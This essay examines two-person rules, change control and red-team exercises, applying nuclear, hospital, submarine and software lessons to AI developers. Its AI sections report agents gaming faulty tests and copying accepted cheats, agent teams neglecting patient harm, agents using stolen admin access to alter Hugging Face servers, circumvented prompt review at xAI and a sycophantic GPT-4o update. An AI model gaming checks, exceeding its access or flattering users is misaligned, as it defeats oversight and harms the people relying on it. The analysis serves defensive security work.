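Locks and codes enforce the rule when nobody is watching. Some critical components sit in a vault with two padlocks on every entrance, and no one person may be able to open both. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) applies a similar restriction to missile launch codes, so that no individual, courier team or installation team may have access at one time to everything needed to enable or launch a weapon. Two officers staff each underground launch centre, and both must authenticate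 an order before acting on it. The two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in time, according to *Two-man rule*, a short primer by President and the Bomb.

One officer may sleep on duty, but both must be awake when the risk is higher, such as when the container of authentication codes is unlocked or most kinds of visitor are in the room. The Air Force also plans for the possibility of both officers colluding. In normal operation, at least two launch centres monitor each missile, and each centre can block a launch. If only one centre sends a launch command, a timer gives the others at least 30 minutes to notice and stop it.

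### How much a second check is worth

Suppose a checker misses one error in 100. If two checkers fail independently, both will miss the same error one time in 10,000, so adding a second person appears to make the process a hundred times safer.

People who work together are rarely independent. They had the same training, read the same checklist and are tired at the same hour. If a fraction b of each checker's misses comes from a cause that affects both, the chance that both miss is approximately

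bp + ((1 − b)p)²

With b = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about one in 925. A shared cause behind a tenth of the misses removes more than nine tenths of the apparent benefit. The table covers other values and a third checker, again with p = 0.01.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two checkers both miss | Three checkers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
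| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

When a tenth of the misses share a cause, a third checker adds almost nothing. An organisation would gain far more by making the two checkers less alike, for example by giving them different sources of information.

The calculation also assumes that each person checks as carefully in a pair as they would alone. Scott Sagan questioned this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written after the attacks of September 2001, when experts were urging the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites. He described three ways extra guards could reduce security. A single cause may defeat all of them, each may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. Leaving the work to others can cancel the whole benefit of a partner. If two people relax until each misses one error in ten, even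 with full independence they will both miss one in 100, which is no better than one careful person.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that it is wrong to assume guards do not affect each other's performance, and noted that the same problem arises wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common causes. A simulation can show that the argument is coherent, but not how often real guards behave this way.

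Sagan's warning applies only partly to two-person rules. An extra guard with his own keys is one more person who could turn traitor, but requiring two people to act together does not create this risk, as long as neither can bypass the rule. Shirking is a more serious concern, because a person who expects a colleague to check may well check less.

### Double-checking medicines

The best measurements of two-person rules come from hospitals, because many require two nurses to check high-risk medicines and errors are common enough to count. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020) describes a study in which observers followed 298 nurses in an Australian children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared what the patient received with the medical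 record.

Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Two nurses took part in all but 231 of these. However, the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. In the other 3,296 double checks, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for instance by reading out the calculated dose and asking for agreement. Researchers call this a primed check.

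When a double check was compulsory, the odds of an error were 11% lower than with a single check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the study found no clear benefit. When the double check was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds were 29% lower, with an interval from 5% to 46% lower. Perhaps people check more attentively when they decide for themselves that a dose needs it. The checks were not randomly assigned, so the nurses who chose to double-check may also have been more careful in general.

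*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the procedure. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. A later review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, suggests that the poor results may reflect vague definitions of double-checking and limited reporting of whether nurses carried it out.

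Some results are more favourable. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018), found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. This 29% reduction is worthwhile but far short of the hundredfold improvement that independence would give. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a similar figure, a 30% lower risk of omitted doses.

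Simulations show how double checks fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams made 29 errors that a double check could still have caught, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists the usual obstacles, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary.

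These studies concern honest mistakes by busy people. They provide little evidence on whether a second person deters theft, since a nurse who reads the dose aloud is not trying to deceive anyone. But they give strong reason not to treat a second signature as evidence of a second check. An AI developer's checks are primed if its approvers mostly see a colleague's summary of a request and click to agree.

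### Nuclear missiles and airliner cockpits

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 bomber with 12 cruise missiles that were due for retirement. All 12 should have been carrying dummy warheads, but six had nuclear ones. The aircraft stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, and flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next day. About 36 hours passed before anyone realised that the warheads were missing.

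Several crews had a duty to check the missiles. The airmen who took them out of storage used an out-of-date schedule and did not inspect the warheads properly. The crew that collected the missiles also missed the mistake, and the bomber's navigator inspected only the side of the aircraft that held the dummies. Each group could reasonably assume that the previous one had checked. In terms of the formula, nearly all the misses had a common cause, the belief that the missiles were unarmed.

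The strictest rules apply to objects that people know to be nuclear weapons. The airmen had mistaken the missiles for dummies, so they also had no reason to call for guards or a formal transfer of custody. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a copy of its weights that someone has saved under an ordinary name for an experiment. Two-person approval protects only the files that the company knows to be weights, so an accurate inventory is as important as the approval.

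Airlines adopted and then relaxed a two-person rule within about two years. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Within days, the European aviation safety agency recommended that at least two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. In practice, a flight attendant came in whenever a pilot went to the toilet. In 2016 the agency let airlines decide whether to keep the rule after assessing the risks, and in 2017 Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German carriers dropped it.

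Their main argument was that swapping people in and out kept the armoured door open more often and for longer, which could help a hijacker. A flight attendant could still have opened the door for the captain, which weakens the objection that few attendants could recognise a wrong autopilot setting and so would fail the Air Force's test for a second person. Deliberate crashes by airline pilots are too rare for statistics to settle whether the rule made flying safer. The episode shows that a second person can bring risks of their own, and that a regulator needs to weigh these before making the rule permanent.

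### Approval by two people at AI developers

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include two-party control over employees' access to model weights. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A separate procedure requires additional reviews for some changes to sensitive code.

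Anthropic says its two-party system is meant to make it less likely that an attacker who takes over one account can reach the weights. It should do this fairly well, since a thief in another country would have to persuade a real colleague to approve access. It is less clear how well the system stops a dishonest employee. The ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anyone who can ask a colleague for approval is therefore outside the threats the standard covers. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as further work, but did not say whether any of these affected the two-party system.

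Google has an older and broader practice, which *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins et al., 2020) calls multi-party authorisation. A second employee must approve a sensitive administrative action before it takes effect. The book covers Google's computer systems in general and does not specify which operations on AI models need approval. It also describes a weakness that any developer would share. If all the approvers use the same centrally managed type of workstation, an attacker who can break into one can probably break into another and approve their own request. Google therefore required a further approval from a separate, more secure device, which makes it harder for one break-in to defeat every approval.

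The draft SL5 Standard covers more actions than Anthropic's published control. Thiergart and colleagues call for dual authorisation of privileged commands, especially operations on the protected models and on the cryptographic keys that guard them. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two people must have the highest clearance. They suggest enforcing dual authorisation cryptographically, by splitting a key so that neither person holds enough of it to act alone, much as the Air Force splits launch codes. Two authorised people must also be present at all times in the areas that house the isolated network. Each company would still draw up its own list of privileged commands, so two companies could both comply while requiring dual authorisation for quite different commands.

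The NIST catalogue behind the draft recommends that organisations consider rotating approvers, to make collusion harder, and plan for emergencies in which waiting for a second person would be dangerous. To allow for such emergencies, AI developers could require two people to start a risky run or copy weights, but let either of them stop a run alone. The missile rules are similar, since launching takes two officers but a single launch centre can block a launch command from another.

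It also matters who chooses the approver. If an employee can pick from 20 colleagues, and each has a 10% chance of approving a bad request, the chance that at least one would approve it is 88% (1 − 0.9^20). A thief who can keep asking will probably find that person. The system should therefore assign the approver and show every earlier refusal.

None of these companies or standards bodies has published how often approvers refuse requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether approvers review requests carefully or approve them automatically. A developer could test its own approvers by planting improper requests among the real ones and counting how many are approved. If approvers refused all of 100 planted requests, the rule of three would put the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of wrongful approvals for such requests at about 3%.

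### An AI agent as the second person

Developers have a practical reason to let AI models approve requests. If a company's agents ask for permission 5,000 times a day and a person spends two minutes on each request, the work will occupy about 21 people full time. These reviewers will probably stop reading closely long before their shifts end. Anthropic already uses its Claude models to help people review routine code changes, especially small updates to changes that someone has already approved.

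The Air Force's criteria are a reasonable test. A second person must understand the task, recognise a wrong act, be in a position to see it, and step in. Two studies from November 2026 give some evidence on whether AI agents meet these criteria, though neither involved approving access to anything dangerous.

Recognising cheating looks like the easiest part of a two-person rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents were given programming problems with a faulty test that only code written to trick it could pass, and the instructions forbade such cheating. An AI reviewer that read the agents' code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Few human reviewers could expect to do better, although all 172 cheats were on the same kind of task and one model reviewed them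 all.

The reviewer's rejections did not stop the cheating. Other agents could see the rejected work in a shared record, and 59 of 172 cheated after seeing it. The record contained a method that worked, though it was labelled as rejected in nearly every case. A developer that uses AI reviewers should therefore hide rejected attempts from the agents doing the work.

A wrong approval does further damage when other agents copy the approved cheat. Of agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When the label said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still copied the cheat. Cheating also spread without labels in networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with only 2% of the rest. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July shared a message board, and most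 of the agents already on it joined in. If agents are supposed to check their neighbours, this kind of spread leads the checkers to take part in the misconduct they should catch.

Warnings from honest agents helped when they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. But once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The choice of model also made a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

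Agents find it harder to step in than to notice a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided a software task among eight programmers that all ran on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the task tested how far the agents would sacrifice patients to save money.

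Teams of agents missed more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

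Srinivasan and colleagues found that none of the review arrangements they tried consistently brought teams of agents back to the level of a single agent. These were giving each programmer its own reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told the reviewers to look specifically for safety problems in the whole system. In transcripts from the sepsis task, teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, discovered the harm less often, and tried to fix it less often when they did discover it. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The link was much weaker on the news task.

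Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and Schwappach and colleagues raise the same concern about nurses. The agents did best when one of them was responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the task. This combination brought teams close to the single agent's level in nearly every case, with one exception being Opus 4.6 on the news task, where teams remained 8 points worse. The study covers only Claude models, and it measures a difficult trade-off between two stated goals rather than the ability to spot a forbidden act. Still, the remedy resembles the nuclear rule, under which each member of the pair has a personal duty to stop the other.

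Independence is the hardest condition for an AI agent to meet. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so b in the formula could be close to 1, and a second copy would then add almost no protection. Models from different developers should be less alike, although they may have learned from much of the same data, and nobody has published a value of b for them. A developer could estimate b by giving both models the same planted errors and comparing the number that both miss with the number expected by chance.

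An AI reviewer is useful alongside two people, but it is a poor replacement for either of them when a mistake would be irreversible, as with copying weights out of an enclave. The case for relying on one is much stronger for routine requests, because in practice the alternative is often a tired person clicking "approve". The reviewer should be a different model from the one making the request, see the original request instead of the requester's summary, and have explicit responsibility for refusing. The requester should also have no way to influence it beforehand. Hospitals found this hard to ensure with people, who talk to each other, but a developer can enforce it in software.

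## Change control

Under change control, nobody may alter an approved system without review, authorisation and a record. Engineers use it because many failures start when somebody changes a working system for a good reason without foreseeing the effect. It is the core of configuration management, the wider discipline of knowing exactly what a system consists of at any moment. It differs from a two-person rule, which governs single acts such as opening a vault or copying model weights.

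### How a controlled change works

Suppose a shipyard wants to fit a newer type of valve to a submarine.

1. Engineers set a baseline, the approved state of the system. Drawings and parts lists show which valve is in place, what it is made of and which tests it passed.
2. Someone requests the change in writing and gives a reason.
3. Engineers assess the effects. The new valve might need a different seal, or close too slowly to stop a flood.
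4. A person with authority to accept the risk approves or refuses the request.
5. Workers make the change exactly as approved.
6. Someone else verifies the work by inspecting and pressure-testing it.
7. The yard records what it did and updates the baseline.

If the yard skips the last step, the next engineer will assess the submarine from drawings that no longer match it. An accurate baseline also helps to catch tampering. An inspector who finds a part that is not in the drawings knows that somebody bypassed the procedure or forgot the paperwork. RAND's benchmark for SL3 applies the same idea to computers by comparing each machine with a stored copy of its approved configuration.

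### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told a congressional committee that the US Navy believes a pipe joint failed and let seawater into the engine room. In the Navy's account, spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air lines that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

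The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. At its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel, and found 14% substandard. If the rest were similar, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 bad joints. The cause of its sinking is still disputed. In *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, Cox (2018) notes that, according to acoustic experts, any leak at that depth would have made a loud noise, and recordings of the sinking contain none.

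The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, within two months. It aims to give "maximum reasonable assurance" that a submarine's hull will keep water out and that the crew can recover from flooding. Its strict rules apply inside a certification boundary, which contains only the structures, systems and components critical to those two aims. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor.

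Work inside the boundary follows a procedure called re-entry control. The people who authorise, perform and certify the work all sign paperwork that identifies the job and the standard it must meet. They must also produce "objective quality evidence", such as weld records and pressure-test results, which the Navy keeps for the life of the submarine. According to Sullivan, the Navy will not certify a submarine that lacks these records, however skilled the workers were.

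Three separate offices take part in certifying a submarine. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and compliance, the technical authority sets engineering standards and rules on exceptions, and the safety and quality office audits the work. Any of them can halt certification until the others have resolved its concern. Eccles (2013), in *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy*, calls this a separation of powers. Under this arrangement, a programme manager whose submarine is late cannot waive the standard to save time.

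The weak point of change control is that the evidence can be false. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former metallurgist lab director pleads guilty to major fraud on USA*, the head of metallurgy at the Navy's leading supplier of cast submarine steel falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches. The foundry had been producing substandard castings for 30 years when a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards in 2017. An auditor who only checks that every record exists and is signed will not find this kind of fraud, so someone has to repeat a sample of the tests.

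### What the submarine record proves

According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat from 1915 to 1963, about one every three years. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. The Naval Sea Systems Command confirms that no certified submarine has been lost. Some admirers claim more, as in testimony published by the MIT Energy Initiative that omits Scorpion and credits the programme with ending submarine losses.

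Sixteen losses in 48 years is about 0.33 a year. No certified submarine has been lost in the 63 years since 1963, so the rule of three puts the upper bound on their loss rate at 3/63, or about 0.05 a year. Even at that bound, the rate is a seventh of the earlier one. Including the loss of Scorpion, to cover the whole fleet, raises the bound to about 0.075 a year, which is still less than a quarter of the earlier rate, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

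SUBSAFE may not have caused all of the decline in losses. Cox warns that any total depends on what counts as a loss, since some submarines sank before commissioning or while being towed to the scrapyard. He lists 12 commissioned submarines that sank by accident between 1915 and 1963, outside the Second World War. Adding the six accidental losses he includes in the wartime total makes 18, so 16 is a reasonable figure but not a firm one. The causes of the 12 losses are more informative than the total.

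| What happened | Submarines | Whether SUBSAFE addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with another vessel | 5 | Only by improving the chance of recovery |
| Running aground | 1 | No |
| Fire and battery explosions | 1 | No |
| Hull corrosion, open or faulty air intakes, failure on a deep dive | 5 | Yes |

SUBSAFE could have prevented perhaps five of these losses, or about 0.10 a year. The upper bound on the rate since then is 0.05 a year, which is only enough to conclude that losses of this kind have roughly halved. The true improvement is probably larger, because at the old rate the chance of 63 years without such a loss would be about one in 700.

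Several other changes could explain the rest. Nuclear submarines spend little time on the surface, where collisions were common, and depend less on batteries that can explode. Navigation has improved, and the fleet is smaller than it was in the Cold War. After Thresher sank, the Navy also reviewed submarine design, training and operations, and SUBSAFE was only part of the result. Losses had already slowed before then. Three of the 12 submarines sank between 1946 and 1963, half the rate of 1915 to 1941.

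The Soviet and Russian navies provide a rough comparison. Cox lists seven of their submarines that sank in service between 1968 and 2000. Five were nuclear-powered, so modern equipment was not enough to prevent losses. But most of the seven sank after fires, explosions or a collision, causes that SUBSAFE does not cover, so the comparison is better evidence for American submarine practice as a whole than for SUBSAFE.

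The clean record also includes periods when SUBSAFE was not working as intended. A review in the mid-1980s found that staff had begun to treat its standards as goals rather than requirements. Submarines also sailed with steel from the fraudulent foundry without sinking. Generous safety margins, or luck, must have made up for those lapses. In SUBSAFE's favour, USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain at high speed in 2005 and still surfaced, the kind of recovery the programme tries to ensure. The programme very probably saved lives, but nobody can say how many.

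### Contrary evidence from software

Many software companies use a form of strict change control in which a senior manager, or a board from outside the team, must approve each significant change. DORA, a research group owned by Google, tested whether this works in its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019). It surveyed almost 1,000 software professionals and sorted their teams into four performance levels by how quickly they released changes, how often the changes failed and how fast they recovered. Respondents whose organisations required outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

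The proposed explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches. A large batch is harder to understand, and when it fails, finding the responsible part takes longer. The survey data supported this. DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automated tests to catch faults early.

A survey taken at one time can't establish whether the boards or the unreliable software came first. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so some companies may have had boards because their software was unreliable. The companies also reported their own performance.

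The kind of failure matters more for frontier AI. DORA defined a failed change as one that degraded the service and needed a remedy, such as a quick fix or a return to the previous version. These failures are common, visible and usually reversible. If an outside board prevented one catastrophe in every 10,000 changes, it would lower the failure rate by 0.01 percentage points, too little to detect in a survey where the three better groups all had typical rates of 0–15%. The survey is therefore good evidence against boards as a way of reducing everyday faults, but almost no evidence about whether they prevent disasters. The warning about large batches probably applies to both kinds of failure, since a dangerous interaction is easier to miss among 200 changes than among two.

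SUBSAFE and DORA conflict less than they appear to. The Navy keeps its strictest rules for a limited set of parts, and DORA lists treating all changes equally as a mistake. An organisation could follow both by requiring slow, independent review for a few dangerous kinds of change and quick review by a colleague for everything else, though it would have to identify the dangerous changes correctly.

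### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to an estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it took ten days for about 99% of the computers running its software to come back online.

CrowdStrike already had careful change control for its program code. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that staff tested each new version, used it themselves, and then released it to early adopters before everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty update was configuration data, which the company did not define as code. Such data described new attacks for the program to look for, and CrowdStrike sent it out quickly, without staging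 the release or giving customers a choice.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definition file, which listed 21 inputs for a certain kind of check, and the program, which supplied only 20. In testing and in four earlier updates, the update files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. The July update was the first to require a particular value there, and the program read past the end of its list and crashed. An automatic validator had approved the update because it, too, was designed for 21 inputs.

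An approval board would probably have missed the error too, since its members would have seen the same definition file and four successful releases. A staged release would have exposed it within minutes. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases for this kind of data and given customers more control over when they receive it.

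Staging works well against faults that appear quickly and obviously. It would be much less effective against a backdoor in an AI model, which would show no sign of trouble at any stage until somebody used the trigger phrase.

CrowdStrike made the mistake of using file type to decide which changes its controls covered. A better rule is based on what a change could do if it were wrong, whatever the change consists of. AI developers have to make the same judgement about their own systems.

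### The steps at an AI developer

At an AI developer, the system to be controlled includes much more than code. The table shows how the first and sixth steps, setting a baseline and verifying a change, apply to six parts of that system. The system prompt, in the third row, is the set of instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation.

| What changes | What the baseline records | How to verify a change |
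|---|---|---|
| Training code | The exact version of every program, including those that score the model's answers | Review by a colleague, automated tests, a small trial run |
| Training data | The source, filtering and digital fingerprint of each data set | Automatic screening, with people reading samples |
| System prompt | The full text in use and who approved it | The same test questions before and after |
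| Weights | A fingerprint of each saved version | Tests of behaviour on the exact file that will run |
| Internal use | Which models staff and agents may run, with which tools and monitoring | Tests with those tools attached |
| Release | The model, prompt, filters and tools as a set | Tests of the whole product, then a staged release |

The draft SL5 Standard covers the first two rows with its rules on signed code and screened data. Its *Security Architecture Overview* adds that people as well as software must check outside data, and says that even the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

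The computers a company uses to train and test its models also need a baseline, because AI agents may alter them. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes agents doing so from 26 June to 4 July 2026. Using stolen administrator access, they installed plug-ins on the company's package server, and one created a permanent user account. Responders discovered the changes on 5 July, after the server had failed. A daily comparison with an approved baseline could have exposed the new account much sooner. But OpenAI's staff had already let the tests continue after one alert, so they might have done the same after another.

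The effects of a change to the training environment can also outlast the environment. A company can rebuild a server in a day, but anything a model learned on it stays in the weights until someone notices and retrains the model. The agents that set up a new message board on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the unauthorised internet access were available, though the timing does not prove that the model learned this behaviour in training.

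### Prompt changes at xAI

Editing a system prompt takes seconds and can affect every user at once. In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, briefly had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). Users noticed the instruction because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company removed the instruction.

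Three months later, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. According to xAI's explanation, reprinted by VentureBeat, someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and "our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". The company did not name the person or explain how they got round the review. If an employee can do that, the review works only when employees choose to follow it. A stronger system would load only prompts that carry a second person's electronic signature.

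xAI promised to add checks that would stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to set up round-the-clock monitoring, and to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Outsiders can check only the last of these, and the results are mixed. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic posts, which xAI blamed partly on a line in its prompt. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this line had never appeared in the published history. He noted that xAI updated the public copy by hand and recommended that it do so automatically whenever the live prompt changed. By September 2026, the list of public repositories kept by xAI showed that it had last updated the prompts on 18 November 2025.

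The published copy is therefore an unreliable baseline, because readers cannot tell whether it matches the prompt in use. xAI was still more open than some rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found in November 2025 that Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their most advanced models.

### A withdrawn update at OpenAI

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it markedly sycophantic. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Willison (2025) compares OpenAI's account to a good report on a technical outage, and notes that the model had already had five major updates since its launch.

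The procedure failed at the assessment and authorisation steps. According to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary of the company's account, the update combined several changes that together weakened the main signal keeping the model's behaviour in check. One change rewarded answers that users liked. Automated tests and a limited trial with users gave good results. Some expert testers thought the model "felt slightly off", but OpenAI gave too little weight to their doubts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that the company had asked testers to focus on tone and style, without telling them to look for sycophancy.

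In SUBSAFE, an office with similar doubts could have stopped certification until someone resolved them. OpenAI later moved in that direction, saying that problems with a model's behaviour would now block a launch and adding an early testing phase.

A developer that decides not to release a model must still decide whether staff and agents may use it inside the company. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for customers, so a check at release would not have caught it. Developers therefore need a separate authorisation step before they give a new model access to internal tools. Some proposals would add a compulsory wait at the same point, before the model helps to build a much stronger one.

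### Why line-by-line review misses the effects of training

When a programmer changes ordinary software, a reviewer can usually read the altered lines and work out what they will do. A reviewer can't predict the effect of a change to a model's training this way. For example, a developer might change one number in the training code to double how much users' approval counts. The reviewer can confirm that the number matches the request, but its effect is spread over billions of weights, and comparing the old and new weights would produce only a long list of slightly different numbers.

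A submarine engineer who replaces a valve can limit testing to the pipes connected to it. Neural networks have no such boundaries, and training a model to be more agreeable may alter how it handles medical questions or computer code. Developers therefore have to repeat their behavioural tests after every retraining, including tests that seem unrelated to the change.

Even a long series of tests can miss an uncommon behaviour. If the new model does something dangerous in one conversation in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 test conversations will not reveal it (0.9999^1,000). With ten million conversations a day, users would encounter it about 1,000 times daily. Testing many behaviours at once can also produce false alarms. If a company runs 500 tests and each has a 5% chance of mistaking random variation for a real change, every retraining will produce about 25 false alarms. Staff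 may then start to dismiss real alarms, so the company should repeat any failed test on fresh examples before deciding.

Because assessment is so uncertain, the ability to undo a change becomes more important. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within days because it still had the earlier version. A developer that publishes its weights cannot take them back from people who have downloaded them. Developers also cannot reverse what an agent has already done to other people's computers. Changes that nobody can undo should get the slowest and most independent review.

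### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Review by a colleague assumes that the author and the reviewer are different people. This assumption can fail now that AI models write most of the code at the leading developers. If an employee asks an agent for a change, reads the result and approves it, one person has controlled the change from start to finish. According to DORA, the purpose of separating the two roles is to prevent this. The employee should count as the author, and somebody else should review the code.

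The other assumption is that people write code slowly enough for their colleagues to read it. Suppose 20 reviewers can each read 20 changes a day carefully, and agents produce 600. The backlog grows by 200 a day, and after 20 working days it equals ten days' work for the whole team. Managers will be tempted to let reviewers skim, or to combine changes into larger batches, which DORA linked to more failures. Limiting the size of each change would help reviewers but would not reduce the total they have to read.

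Automated tests can take over part of the work, provided the agent that wrote the code did not also write the tests. Otherwise the same misunderstanding may affect both, as happened with CrowdStrike's program and its test files. The agents in Vaid's experiments also wrote code designed to exploit a faulty test. An agent should therefore not be able to change the tests used to check its work.

Developers have too much code for people to read all of it closely, so they have to choose what to prioritise. The strongest candidates are the programs and settings that restrain AI agents, such as sandbox settings, monitoring software and access permissions, and the code that scores models during training. Customers will probably complain about a faulty feature, but a fault in the monitoring software may disable the only means of detecting it. Two people should review every change to any of this code,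 and no agent should have permission to make a change without their review.

For everything else, the record of each change matters more now that models write the code. It should include the model and version that wrote the change, the instructions the model had and the person who approved the result. After the steel fraud, the Navy was able to monitor the substandard parts because it could identify the submarines that contained them. A developer that discovers a hidden loyalty in one of its models will similarly have to find all the code that model wrote.

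## Red-team exercises

In a red-team exercise, a team plays the attacker against a company's real defences. The company can use the exercise to find out whether its monitoring software would catch an intruder, which it may not know even after reviewing every change to the software.

How much a red-team exercise reveals depends on how the organisers set it up. The attackers should not report to the people whose work they are testing, and they should have the same skills, tools and time as the enemy the defences are meant to stop. Defenders should get little or no notice, because people who expect an attack are unusually alert. Both sides need to agree the rules beforehand, for safety and so that nobody can change them to avoid losing. Somebody must also be responsible for fixing the weaknesses the team finds.

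### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises, at each commercial nuclear plant every three years. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises worked in 2025. Inspectors walk round the site, study the guards' positions and use a mock-up of the plant to work through possible attacks. They then write scenarios aimed at likely weak points, with help from serving members of US special operations forces.

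A mock adversary force with simulated weapons tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. The plant's normal guards stay on duty while a second guard force fights the mock attackers. If the exercise exposes a serious weakness, the plant may need temporary protection while it works on a permanent fix.

The attackers are modelled on the design-basis threat, the official description of the attack a plant must be able to defeat. The guards know an exercise is coming because inspectors visit beforehand, but they should not know the scenario.

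In 2025 the NRC completed 33 exercises at 17 power plants and one nuclear fuel facility.

| Outcome | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out their protective strategy successfully | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers reached some of the equipment they needed, but not all | 1 |
| Ineffective | The site did not show that it could carry out its strategy effectively | 2 |
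| Indeterminate | Something went wrong with the exercise itself | 0 |

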